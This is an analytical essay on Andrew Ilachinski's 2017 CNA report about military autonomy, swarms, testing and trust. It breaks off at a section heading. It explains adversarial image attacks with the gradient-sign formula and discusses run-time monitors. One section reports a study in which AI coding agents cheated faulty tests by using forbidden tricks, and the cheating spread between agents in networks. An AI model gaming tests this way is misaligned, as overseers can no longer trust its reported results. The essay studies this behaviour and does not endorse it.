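# Andrew Ilachinski's "AI, Robots, and Swarms" (CNA, 2017): unpredictability, testing and trust in military autonomy

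## The report, its purpose and its definition of autonomy

In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, Andrew Ilachinski surveyed artificial intelligence, robotics and swarming (robots coordinating in groups without a central controller) and asked what they would mean for American weapons. He finished the report for the US Department of Defense in January 2017, and his employer, the non-profit research organisation CNA, released it that June. CNA's initials come from the Center for Naval Analyses. Its analysts practise operations research, using mathematics, simulation and field observation to work out how military forces perform and how they might perform better.

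Ilachinski is a physicist by training, with a doctorate from the State University of New York at Stony Brook. He specialises in complex adaptive systems, in which many parts interact and adjust to one another. According to his CNA staff biography, *Andrew Ilachinski*, he developed two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare, ISAAC and EINSTein. In these simulations, each soldier follows a few local rules and the analyst watches what the whole force does. The report reflects throughout his years of watching simple rules produce battles that nobody scripted.

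The report contains no experiment. Ilachinski calls the study "exploratory" and gives it three goals: to identify technical issues and gaps in analysis, to provide a roadmap, and to recommend further studies. He supports the argument with more than 150 references and over 725 footnotes. The sources range from journal articles and Pentagon directives to magazine stories and an investment bank's market forecasts, so any single fact in the report is about as reliable as the source cited for it.

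### Three tenets and a thesis

The argument starts from three tenets. One is that affordable computing power may match the human brain within 10 to 15 years, if the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second. Another is that narrow AI, software built for one kind of task, already regularly beats people at such tasks. Ilachinski's examples include backgammon in 1992, chess in 1997, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and the board game Go in 2016. The third starts from the Pentagon's purchases of medium-sized and larger drones, which fell from 1,211 in fiscal year 2012 to 54 in 2014 and 31 in 2017, although its drone-related spending stayed in the billions of dollars. Ilachinski gives two reasons for the fall. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had driven the earlier purchases, and industry had developed most of the technology, which the military bought "in droves" once it saw the use.

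From these he draws his core thesis, that military operations research has an enormous opportunity to help the Pentagon make sense of new AI and robotics. Analysts could serve as impartial intermediaries, matching what the military needs with what commercial and academic laboratories make, and could devise new ways to measure how well unmanned systems perform.

The tenets only partly support this thesis, and the comparison with the brain supports it least. A count of operations measures a machine's speed but doesn't show what anyone can program it to do. Ilachinski grants that nothing special happens at the threshold, and he notes that a Chinese supercomputer had already passed it with 93 petaflops, or 9.3 × 10^16 operations a second. CNA's *What is AI?* (2019), a set of slides for a panel discussion, describes a machine with 27,000 graphics processors that reached 10^18 operations a second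 in 2018. About 270 of those processors would match the figure for one brain. The forecast therefore depends on what counts as "affordable", and he names no price. He also overstates the pace of progress when he puts the Go victory less than a decade after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. His own table dates Deep Blue's win to 1997 and the Go victory to 2016.

The record of narrow AI gives the Pentagon a reason to pay attention to commercial laboratories, but less reason to think that the military can simply buy what they make. Ilachinski observes that these systems learn from huge collections of examples (1.2 million labelled images in one competition) and that the Pentagon would have to build its own, because its machines will work in very different surroundings. This need for military data is arguably a better argument for a go-between than anything in the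 tenets.

The claim that industry leads may well be right, but the drone purchasing figures are odd evidence for it, since who developed a drone has no obvious bearing on how many the Air Force needs. Ilachinski quotes better evidence elsewhere, in forecasts that worldwide spending by 2018 would be over $43 billion a year on commercial and industrial robots, against $7.5 billion on military ones. Government money still mattered earlier on. In his timeline, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announces a driverless-car challenge in 2004, five years before Google's prototype.

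If all three tenets hold, the Pentagon needs some connection to commercial AI, but operations researchers need not be the ones to provide it. The Pentagon had opened an office in Silicon Valley for much the same purpose in 2015, and Ilachinski cites it as an example of the liaison he has in mind. He is also open about wanting to show how CNA in particular can help. A research organisation's case for more research also depends on the premise that engineers and military buyers face questions they cannot settle between themselves. The first such question he identifies is what "autonomy" means, since he could find no agreed definition.

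The report describes AI as it stood in 2016. Ilachinski judged that machines understood language well enough only for basic tasks, such as simple instructions in a limited vocabulary, and he treated good performance across many kinds of task as an unsolved problem. A single general-purpose language model can now hold an open-ended conversation, interpret images, write software and work through long tasks with little help. His definitions therefore matter more in practice than they did when he wrote of autonomous systems arriving "if and when".

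### Automated machines, autonomous machines and human control

Ilachinski calls a system automated if it carries out a fixed set of scripted actions, usually in a structured, unchanging setting. An autonomous system can "independently compose and select among alternative courses of action" to reach a goal. It draws on what it knows about the world, itself and its immediate situation, and it has to cope with circumstances that its designers did not foresee. Even a fast or deadly machine is only automated if engineers specified all its responses in advance.

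He then sorts weapons by a separate test, which he takes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The test is what a person does once the weapon is active:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets under supervision, and a person can step in and stop it.
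- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human action.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, is an on-the-loop weapon, which means it can detect a target and fire by itself while an operator watches. The operator can stop it, but needs time to notice a malfunction, understand it and choose a command. Ilachinski counted at least 30 countries with similar supervised defences and noted that they had used them only defensively, and against objects such as missiles, rockets and aircraft.

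The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small missile-like aircraft that circles over an area in search of a target. Its users choose the area and the kind of target, which is enemy radar. The Harpy then finds a particular radar and dives into it without anyone approving that choice. Ilachinski lists it among weapons with a human on the loop and, a few pages later, uses it as his example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. He describes it both times as "fire-and-forget", which fits only the out-of-the-loop category.

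Ilachinski's two ways of classifying machines can conflict. Judged by human control, the Harpy is fully autonomous, but it follows a pre-programmed search and pre-programmed targeting criteria, so by his other definition it looks automated. A drone that worked out its own route and tactics but needed human permission to fire would be an autonomous machine but only a semi-autonomous weapon. Ilachinski acknowledges the "semantic confusion" but does not resolve it. This affects what one may conclude later, because concerns about machines making unforeseen plans apply much more to the hypothetical drone, while concerns about killing without human approval apply much more to the Harpy.

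### Why one number will not do

Engineers had long tried to avoid such confusion with scales. The best-known, proposed by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the human makes every decision and takes every action. At level 5 the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human limited time to veto the option before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

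In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating a machine's level of automation separately for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone might score high on the first two and low on the third. The designer then adjusts each level twice, first for its effects on the operator's workload, situational awareness and complacency, and then for reliability and cost.

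Ilachinski objects that the middle levels of such schemes are vague, so that placing a machine on them takes a good deal of personal judgement, and that none of the schemes takes the mission into account. The second objection is stronger, because a vehicle that can drive itself across an empty test range may be unable to do so in a crowded street, and a level assigned to the vehicle alone cannot reflect that difference.

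### The ALFUS framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to put the context back. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems or ALFUS, dates from 2004. As Ilachinski describes it, an assessor rates a system on three axes:

- mission complexity, which covers such things as duration, rules of engagement and the need to work with others;
- environmental complexity, which covers terrain, weather, light and radio interference, among other things;
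- human independence, which rises as the machine does more of the sensing, analysis and planning without its operator.

Each axis summarises more detailed measurements, such as the share of the mission that the onboard computers plan and execute. The assessor can then combine the scores into one number, in effect a weighted average:

L = w₁M + w₂E + w₃H, where the three weights add up to 1.

In a made-up example, a surveillance drone flies two missions with the same hardware and software and gets a score from 0 to 10 on each. On the first, it photographs fixed points in open desert in clear weather. On the second, it follows a car through a city while an adversary jams its radio signals, and its operator has to step in repeatedly.

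| | Desert survey | City pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity (M) | 2 | 7 |
| Environmental complexity (E) | 1 | 8 |
| Human independence (H) | 9 | 3 |
| Overall level, equal weights | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Overall level, weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The three separate scores are much more informative than the overall level. They show that the drone manages almost alone on an easy job and needs a lot of help on a hard one. With equal weights, the overall level rates the drone as more autonomous in the city, where its operator is busiest. If human independence counts for three-fifths of the total, the order reverses, even though nothing about the drone has changed between the last two rows.

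Ilachinski himself points out that ALFUS has no objective method for turning the scores into a level and no standard way to break a mission into tasks. With ten steps on each axis, it also allows a thousand combinations, which is more detail than most buyers could use. He also objects that a higher level automatically counts as better under ALFUS, although a remote-controlled robot may be the wiser choice for bomb disposal. He quotes a 2014 study for the US Army Corps of Engineers that called the framework "too vague and too complex" for testing and criticized it for lacking test procedures. He still thinks it is worth building on, chiefly because it takes mission and surroundings into account, but NIST's work on it had stalled by 2016.

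### The Defense Science Board's alternative

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon on science and technology, went further in 2012 and recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It reasoned that every autonomous system is a joint system of people and machines. A programme manager who tries to move a vehicle up a scale of autonomy will focus on the vehicle and neglect the displays and controls its operators use to understand it. People then have to fill the gaps, which takes manpower that the machine was supposed to save.

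The Board sketched an Autonomous System Reference Framework to replace levels of autonomy, and Ilachinski describes it as three views of the same design. The cognitive echelon view concerns who uses the autonomy. In the city pursuit, the drone's pilot cares about steering, while the mission commander cares about whether anyone finds the car. The mission dynamics view concerns when the autonomy is used. A drone may take off and land by itself but hand control back to a person for targeting. The third view covers what a design gives up as it gains autonomy. For example, a drone tuned to the missions its designers expect may be brittle on others, and one that follows its plan efficiently may continue after the plan has stopped making sense. An operator who coordinates many vehicles may receive more data than they can handle.

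These questions are useful to a designer and avoid the false precision of the weighted average, but Ilachinski finds that they lack the detail needed to apply them. The Board offered its framework only as a starting point, and he judges it even less specific than ALFUS. It has no scores, so a buyer could not use it to compare two drones or to write a requirement for a contractor. He therefore recommends a new framework that draws on both and is as objective as possible. That may be asking too much, because someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a jammed radio link relative to a crowded street, and he faulted the ten-point scales for this kind of judgement.

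## Why the report expects autonomous weapons and swarms to behave unpredictably

Ilachinski expects autonomous weapons to surprise their operators, and he draws on three fields to argue this. Machine learning produces programs whose decisions nobody can explain. Complexity scientists have found that systems with many interacting parts behave in ways that inspecting the parts would not reveal. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually fail, however careful their operators are. Ilachinski applies all of this to robotic swarms, which are hard to design and supervise.

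### Learned systems

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled Lee so much that he left the room for 15 minutes. Instead of writing rules for good play, DeepMind's engineers had trained neural networks, which are layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights, on about 30 million moves from human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. Ilachinski observes that anyone could see which move AlphaGo chose in a given position, but the function connecting the position to the move was "effectively invisible". He expects the same of any weapon that engineers train this way.

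Ilachinski wrongly writes that AlphaGo does not look ahead and chooses each move from a single, holistic assessment of the board. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe two kinds of network, one that selects moves and one that evaluates positions. Without any look-ahead, these networks played about as well as the best existing search programs, which may have misled him. But AlphaGo itself combined the networks with a search through possible continuations, and this combination won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. In *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (October 2017), a shorter version of the report, Ilachinski instead describes AlphaGo as choosing a small set of positions for "look ahead".

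The difference matters because a search can leave a record of the continuations a program examined and the value it gave to each, even if engineers cannot explain the values. Engineers can also measure how unusual a move was. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which he won. Both moves were legal and good. A commander might welcome such a surprise from a weapon, and it is poor evidence that the weapon would attack the wrong target.

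The picture of a panda that Ilachinski reproduces comes closer to that danger. A network labelled the original photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. With a faint pattern added, too weak for a person to notice, the same network confidently labelled it a gibbon. Ilachinski calls the pattern a "random image", which is wrong in a way that affects his argument. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed it from the network they meant to fool:

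x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the list of pixel values and J measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the answer worse. The method then changes every pixel's value by the same tiny amount, ε, in the direction that makes the answer worse.

As a rough calculation, suppose that an image has 150,000 values and that a small change to any of them moves the network's score for "panda" by one unit. Changes chosen to push the score the same way move it by 150,000 units in total, whereas random changes mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 390, the square root of 150,000. Rain or a noisy sensor is therefore very unlikely to cause this failure, but an enemy who has studied the network could cause it at will. The enemy may not need the exact network, since Ilachinski notes that networks with different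 designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes.

Such attacks can be very effective. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe one network that misclassified 89.4% of their altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still presents the technique as greatly reducing accuracy. But these attacks are a security problem, because they require an enemy. Ilachinski's better argument for erratic behaviour without an enemy's involvement is that the battlefield will differ from the training images, so the machine will encounter scenes it was not trained to recognise.

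### Vehicles as complex adaptive systems

Besides image recognition, Ilachinski lists components that work out an autonomous vehicle's position, build a map, plan a route, aim a weapon and turn plans into movement. The components respond to one another and to the surroundings using only local information, so he calls the vehicle a "prototypical" complex adaptive system, like ant colonies, financial markets and brains.

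Such systems often have several metastable states, so they recover from a small disturbance, but a larger one can push them into a quite different pattern of behavior. A drone might pass a hundred trials in light wind without its testers learning that a strong enough gust would make its steering and route planner work against each other.

The classification rests on a resemblance, though. An ordinary car also has many interacting parts, but its engineers keep most of those interactions weak. Ilachinski does not measure how strongly the parts of any actual vehicle interact, so he shows that emergent behaviour is possible in these machines but not how common it is.

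To show how little it takes to make behaviour hard to predict, he uses a cellular automaton called rule 110. Imagine a row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, centre and right cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

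Under rule 110, a single black cell grows into 11, then 111, 1101 and 11111. A random starting row produces intricate moving structures, and mathematicians have proved that with the right starting row the rule can carry out any computation. Alan Turing's halting theorem shows that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Because rule 110 can carry out any computation, no general method can answer every question about where it will end up either. Ilachinski concludes that its global behaviour "cannot be predicted", giving the example of whether a starting pattern will eventually die out.

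A pattern with a finite number of black cells on a white row never dies out. The cell just left of the pattern is white, with a white cell on its left and a black one on its right, and the table turns this combination, 001, into a black cell in the next row. The pattern also never spreads to the right, because the cell just right of it has the combination 100, which stays white. These two table entries prove both facts, but nobody has a shortcut for working out everything that happens in between.

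Ilachinski also concedes in a footnote that the impossibility result holds strictly only for infinite systems, and the computer in a drone is finite. In his picture of 600 cells over 600 steps, anyone can find the last row by calculating all the rows before it. But a tester can't check every possible starting row, because there are 2^600 of them, or about 4 × 10^180. Testing a weapon exhaustively is even harder, because nobody can list all the situations it might meet.

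His practical point still holds, but this weakens the conclusion one might draw from it. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system will stay within a limit without knowing what it will do inside that limit. Run-time assurance, in which a simple mechanism monitors a complicated one, depends on this. For example, a monitor can turn a drone back at a boundary without predicting its route. But the monitor has to be able to measure whatever it limits. It can check a position against a map fairly easily, but to enforce a rule against firing on civilians it would have to recognise civilians, probably with the same kind of fallible neural network that made the monitor necessary.

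### Normal accidents

In his book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow sorted systems by two properties, interaction and coupling. Interactions are linear if events follow an expected and visible sequence, and complex if parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. (Ilachinski explains "linear" in the narrower mathematical sense, in which small causes produce proportionately small effects.) Coupling is tight if processes run fast, operators cannot switch them off or isolate a failed part, and only one route leads to success. A loosely coupled system has slack, meaning time or room to recover.

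| Interactions | Coupling | What happens when a part fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Loose | Staff isolate the part and carry on | Post office |
| Linear | Tight | The failure is predictable, but only remedies built in beforehand will work | Dam |
| Complex | Loose | The failure may be puzzling, but people have time to find a way round it | University |
| Complex | Tight | The failure spreads before anyone understands it, and a hasty repair may make it worse | Nuclear power station |

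Perrow called accidents in the last group "normal", meaning that the system's design makes them inevitable. Ilachinski says autonomous weapons "inarguably" belong to this group.

Ilachinski quotes at length the case of a DC-10 airliner that crashed at Chicago in 1979. The slats on the left wing, panels that help an aircraft fly slowly, retracted, and the crew lost both the stall warning and the warning that the slats on the two wings were in different positions. American investigators found that a qualified crew could have coped with any one of these problems, but not with all three at once during a critical part of the flight. They traced all three to the separation of an engine and its mounting from the wing. Ilachinski offers the crash as a case of seemingly unrelated events lining up, but because the events shared a cause, it is a poor example of unforeseen coincidence, though a very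 good one of tight coupling.

It is also debatable where autonomous weapons belong in Perrow's scheme. The Phalanx gun is very tightly coupled because it has only seconds to deal with a missile. A surveillance drone designed to circle or fly home when its instruments give conflicting readings has a good deal of slack. Surprising failures can also happen without the kind of complexity Perrow describes. Ilachinski mentions eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down in 2007 as they crossed the international date line, because of an ordinary software fault that testing had missed.

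The claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because any imperfect machine will almost certainly have one if it is used enough. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident on each mission, and missions are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 10% over 1,000 missions and 63% over 10,000. Perrow's theory does not give the accident rate, which a buyer needs to know.

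Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers on "high-reliability organisations" criticised the theory on this ground. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and leave little slack, and found that people there kept serious accidents rare by training constantly, using overlapping checks and letting whoever was closest to a problem deal with it, whatever their rank. Both sides can be right, since an accident may be inevitable in the long run and still very rare.

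The optimists' evidence applies only partly to autonomous weapons. Carrier crews repeat the same operations for years, learn from near misses, and can see trouble coming in time to warn each other. A newly fielded weapon has no such history, and if it acts faster than its operator can follow, the operator can't provide the vigilance that made the other systems safe.

### Designing a swarm

A swarm has many interacting parts by design. In the 1980s the computer scientist Craig Reynolds got simulated birds, which he called Boids, to flock convincingly with three rules:

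- move towards the centre of nearby Boids;
- keep a minimum distance from other objects, including other Boids;
- match the velocity of nearby Boids.

The flock has no leader and none of the rules describes it as a whole, yet the Boids stay together through turns, split to pass an obstacle and then rejoin. Ilachinski used these rules as the core of his own combat simulations. In 2014 researchers at Eötvös University in Hungary flew a flock of real drones outdoors without a central computer. The drones could form rotating rings and queue to pass through a gap in a wall. The researchers had to deal with problems that Reynolds never had to simulate, such as drift in satellite positioning, slow reactions and unreliable radio.

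A military buyer needs rules that will make a swarm behave as it wants, and finding them is harder than watching what a given set of rules produces. Ilachinski reported that no general method for finding such rules existed in November 2016. The most common approach was to adjust the rules by trial and error until the group did roughly the right thing. Engineers could also let software search for rules by imitating natural selection, with no guarantee that it would settle on an answer. A third option was to reward the swarm for good results and let it learn, but it is hard to divide the credit among its members. If 30 drones search a valley and one finds the target, someone has to decide how much the other 29 contributed by ruling out the places where it wasn't.

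Particular tasks can have a method even when there is no general one. Ilachinski describes TERMES, a team of Harvard robots that build with foam bricks, as an example of order emerging from simple rules. He does not mention that its designers, Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal, had solved the reverse problem for this task: a user specifies a structure, and their software generates rules for the individual robots that guarantee its completion. The result shows that emergent behaviour can come with firm guarantees, though a combat swarm would be much harder. Foam bricks stay where a robot puts them, and no enemy knocks them down.

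Swarms also don't fit neatly into the corner of Perrow's scheme where Ilachinski puts autonomous weapons. TERMES keeps building when a robot breaks down, which is a sign of loose coupling. The coupling is much tighter when all the robots share a fault or when one robot can pass an error to the next.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Ilachinski uses a 2013 classification by the human-factors researcher Michael Lewis, which ranks an operator's work by how the effort grows with the number of robots, n. If one command directs the whole group, the effort stays constant. If the robots work independently and each needs attention in turn, it grows in proportion to n. If what one robot should do depends on what the others are doing, it grows faster than n. In the worst case, the operator has to consider all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of robots.

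Suppose that each command takes ten seconds:

| Robots | Pairs | One command for the group | One command per robot | One command per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 435 | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 72.5 minutes |

With five times as many robots, there are 29 times as many pairs. Real tasks are rarely as demanding as the last column suggests, because most robots need to coordinate only with their neighbours. Still, in one experiment that Ilachinski cites, people directing robots that worked together to push boxes soon had almost no attention left for anything else.

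Swarm designers want the operator's workload to stay constant as the swarm grows, and flocking rules achieve this by leaving coordination to the robots. This works only while the robots stay coordinated. A command that is sensible at one moment can split the flock if the operator sends it at another. The operator then has to reunite several groups, perhaps over a slow radio link and with an incomplete picture of where they are, so the workload jumps when there is least time for it. In 2016 Ilachinski knew of no validated scheme for human control of robot teams of any size. A person who is nominally on the loop of a large swarm may therefore be able to stop it but not understand it well enough to know when they should.

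### Cheating that spread between software agents

If the members of a group influence one another, tests on a single member may not predict what the group will do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with AI agents that write software. The agents had to follow a rule while watching what others did, though they were not robots or weapons. Each received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by using a trick its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

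When agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

He also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels on anything. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

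These results support Ilachinski's view that a group can behave in ways that its members do not when alone. They also show that the behavior depends heavily on the details. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid could explain part of the effect. When he told lone agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams who had an empty record and were not told this, only 4 of 68 cheated. An experimenter could find these numbers by testing agents in groups, but nobody would have guessed them from the agents' instructions.

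The study also bears on what Ilachinski calls a "fundamental tradeoff": an AI can reach a given level of performance or people can understand how it does so, but not both. Vaid trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the open model Llama-3.1-8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without the label. The margins of error overlap, so the label may have made little difference, but both scores are well above zero. Vaid did not have to make the model less capable to read it this way, which suggests that the tradeoff is less strict than Ilachinski thought. However, a probe provides only a very partial understanding, since it detects only what its builder trained it to look for.

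## Testing autonomous weapons and deciding how far to trust them

More than four years before Ilachinski finished his report, the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which calls for rigorous verification and validation of any weapon with autonomous functions. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is the right system for its purpose. The directive also calls for realistic trials, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The weapon must work as expected against enemies who adapt to it, and be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead it to attack the wrong target or let someone else take control. After any later change, testers must check that the safety features still work.

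Ilachinski calls such demands laudable, but in the CNA report he expects "few if any" existing Pentagon practices could meet them. He takes his detailed reasons from a Pentagon working group on testing autonomy, which listed four obstacles in 2015: the number of states a system can be in, the complexity of its surroundings, emergent behaviour, and how people and machines interact.

### Four obstacles

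If a drone's behaviour depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining and whether satellite positioning works, those conditions can combine in 2^30 ways, or about 1.07 billion. A tester who tried one combination every second would need 34 years. Ten more conditions would raise that to about 35,000 years, and real conditions such as wind speed have far more than two values.

Testers can't try every combination of conditions, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every combination of any three. This is possible because each test sets all 30 conditions at once, and so covers 4,060 different groups of three. Together, the tests would expose any fault that consistently appears when three particular conditions coincide. Testers can also estimate the accident rate from a sample of missions. To be 95% confident that a weapon has a serious accident on fewer than 1 mission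 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 missions in a row without one. That is feasible in a good simulator but hardly with live flights, and testers have to restart the count after any substantial change to the software. Ilachinski cites an estimate that testing critical software in conventional systems costs seven times as much as developing it, and he expects autonomous systems to cost at least as much to test.

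The calculation also assumes that the sampled missions resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure because commanders want autonomy largely for places where nobody has been able to rehearse. An enemy also seeks out the conditions in which the weapon fails. A fault that turns up in one random image in a million may turn up every time if an enemy prepares the image, as with the altered panda. Testing against an adaptive adversary is therefore a different and harder task than testing in realistic weather.

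Emergent behaviour is hard to test for, partly because testing happens late. Under the practice Ilachinski describes, testers verified a system only after its parts were integrated, when a fault might be too expensive to fix, and validated its requirements only at the end of development. Testers also cannot set a pass mark for behaviour that nobody has imagined. They can run many trials and look for anything odd, but this search may miss things.

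The last obstacle is that a weapon's performance also depends on its operator. Simulated drones can fly thousands of missions overnight, but human operators work in real time and get tired, so far fewer trials can include them. The usual trials also follow a script in a closed setting, whereas operators change their minds as a mission unfolds. A machine that learns from its missions will also need periodic retesting, and Ilachinski says nobody has worked out how often.

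### Replacing the "V" model

Engineers often manage large projects with a plan drawn as a V. They start at the top left with what the customer needs and work down through the overall design to detailed specifications for each part. For a truck-hunting drone, the need to find trucks in woodland becomes a specification for the camera. They then build the parts and work up the right side, assembling them, verifying the whole system against its requirements and finally validating it where it will operate. Each level on the left determines the test at the same level on the right.

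The plan works only if engineers know on the way down the V everything they will have to test on the way up. A drone that keeps learning after delivery breaks this assumption, because it is no longer the same system that passed the tests. Engineers can avoid this problem by freezing the drone's neural network before the trials, but the specification at the top of the V will still be incomplete. Nobody can fully specify what a truck looks like, which is why the engineers trained a network. The training images partly serve as the specification, so testers would have to examine them too.

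The working group proposed flattening the V and testing during and between all stages of development. Most of the testing would then come before the finished weapon reached a range, and the final trials would confirm evidence that engineers had already collected. The group set five goals:

1. Write requirements precisely enough to test, in mathematical form where possible.
2. Collect evidence at every level of design, so that engineers can build up a case for the whole from its parts.
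3. Record and reuse results from simulations, development tests and operational trials.
4. Monitor the system while it runs and keep it within permitted behaviour.
5. Set out a reusable argument that the system is safe, and check that the argument itself is valid.

The fourth goal, run-time assurance, weakens Ilachinski's claim about unpredictability. The working group wanted a mechanism that could "provably constrain" a system to allowable, predictable and recoverable behaviour, and wanted to shift much of the testing to that simpler mechanism. If a monitor checks only whether a drone is inside its area, below its maximum height and within its time limit, testers have eight combinations to consider instead of a billion. Ilachinski reports this goal but doesn't discuss how it affects his argument that complex systems are bound to be unpredictable.

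Engineers have to set the monitor's boundary well inside the real one because the monitor takes time to act. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and the monitor takes two seconds to detect a problem and take over, the drone travels 60 metres before it begins to turn. The monitor also needs a safe action to switch to. A surveillance drone can fly home, but a gun that stops firing at an incoming missile leaves the ship undefended. A monitor that checks positions cannot also recognise civilians, so testers could reasonably certify where and for how long such a weapon operates well before they could certify its choice of targets.

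### Trust as a relation

Even a well-tested weapon needs an operator who knows when to rely on it. Ilachinski adopts John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust in this sense is part of the relationship between operator and machine. It develops as they train and work together, and it can fall again. Operators may ask whether they can redirect the machine, how often it gives false alarms, whether they understand why it acts as it does and how well it copes with disturbances. The answers can help them compare their trust in two machines, or in one machine from month to month, but Ilachinski argues that trust has no absolute measure and no threshold at which an operator should start to trust.

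Operators will use a machine for jobs it cannot do if they trust it too much, and will leave a useful one idle if they trust it too little. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study gave an example from civil aviation, where many airline accidents in the 1990s happened because pilots and flight computers were working toward different goals. A pilot might be trying to stay on the approach to the runway while the computer was commanding a climb for another attempt. The Board also warned that trust earned in one setting may not carry over to another. Ilachinski adds that people forgive other people more readily than they forgive machines, especially when the person quickly admits the mistake.

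Ilachinski calls the difficulty of expressing trust mathematically "a key reason why autonomy is so hard to certify". This conflates an operator's attitude toward the machine, which is hard to measure, with their reliance on it, which an experimenter can count. If a machine labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 90 right, an operator who accepts every label also gets 90 right. One who overrides ten labels at random can expect to get 82 right, and one who overrides ten but catches eight of the machine's errors gets 96. The last two operators intervene equally often, but only the last relies on the machine in the right places. Calibrated trust means this kind of reliance, and testers could measure it by planting known errors in a trial.

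### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles that tracks aircraft and helps the crew fire on them. Ilachinski uses the case to illustrate over-reliance on a machine, but the findings of the official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggest the opposite.

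The ship's recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them, and one reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and put much of the blame on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

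The crew might have held their fire if they had relied more on what Aegis was recording. The equipment also contributed, though less obviously, because its large screens did not show altitude and the officers in charge depended on others to read it out from smaller ones. The shootdown is a good example of the working group's fourth obstacle. The radar would have passed a test on its own, because the problem was how information reached the captain and what people expected to see.

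### Directive 3000.09 is not a ban

Ilachinski writes that Directive 3000.09 "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots". Two pages later, he corrects himself and says that development is "not strictly forbidden" if senior leaders authorise it. He seems at first to have read a list of exemptions as a list of everything the Pentagon allows.

In 2012 the Department of Defense let three groups of weapons go through its ordinary approval process:

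- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

Any other autonomous weapon needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, these officials could request a waiver, but not of the legal review. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

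CSIS describes the senior review as extremely rigorous, but outsiders have little way to check this. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### What changed in 2023

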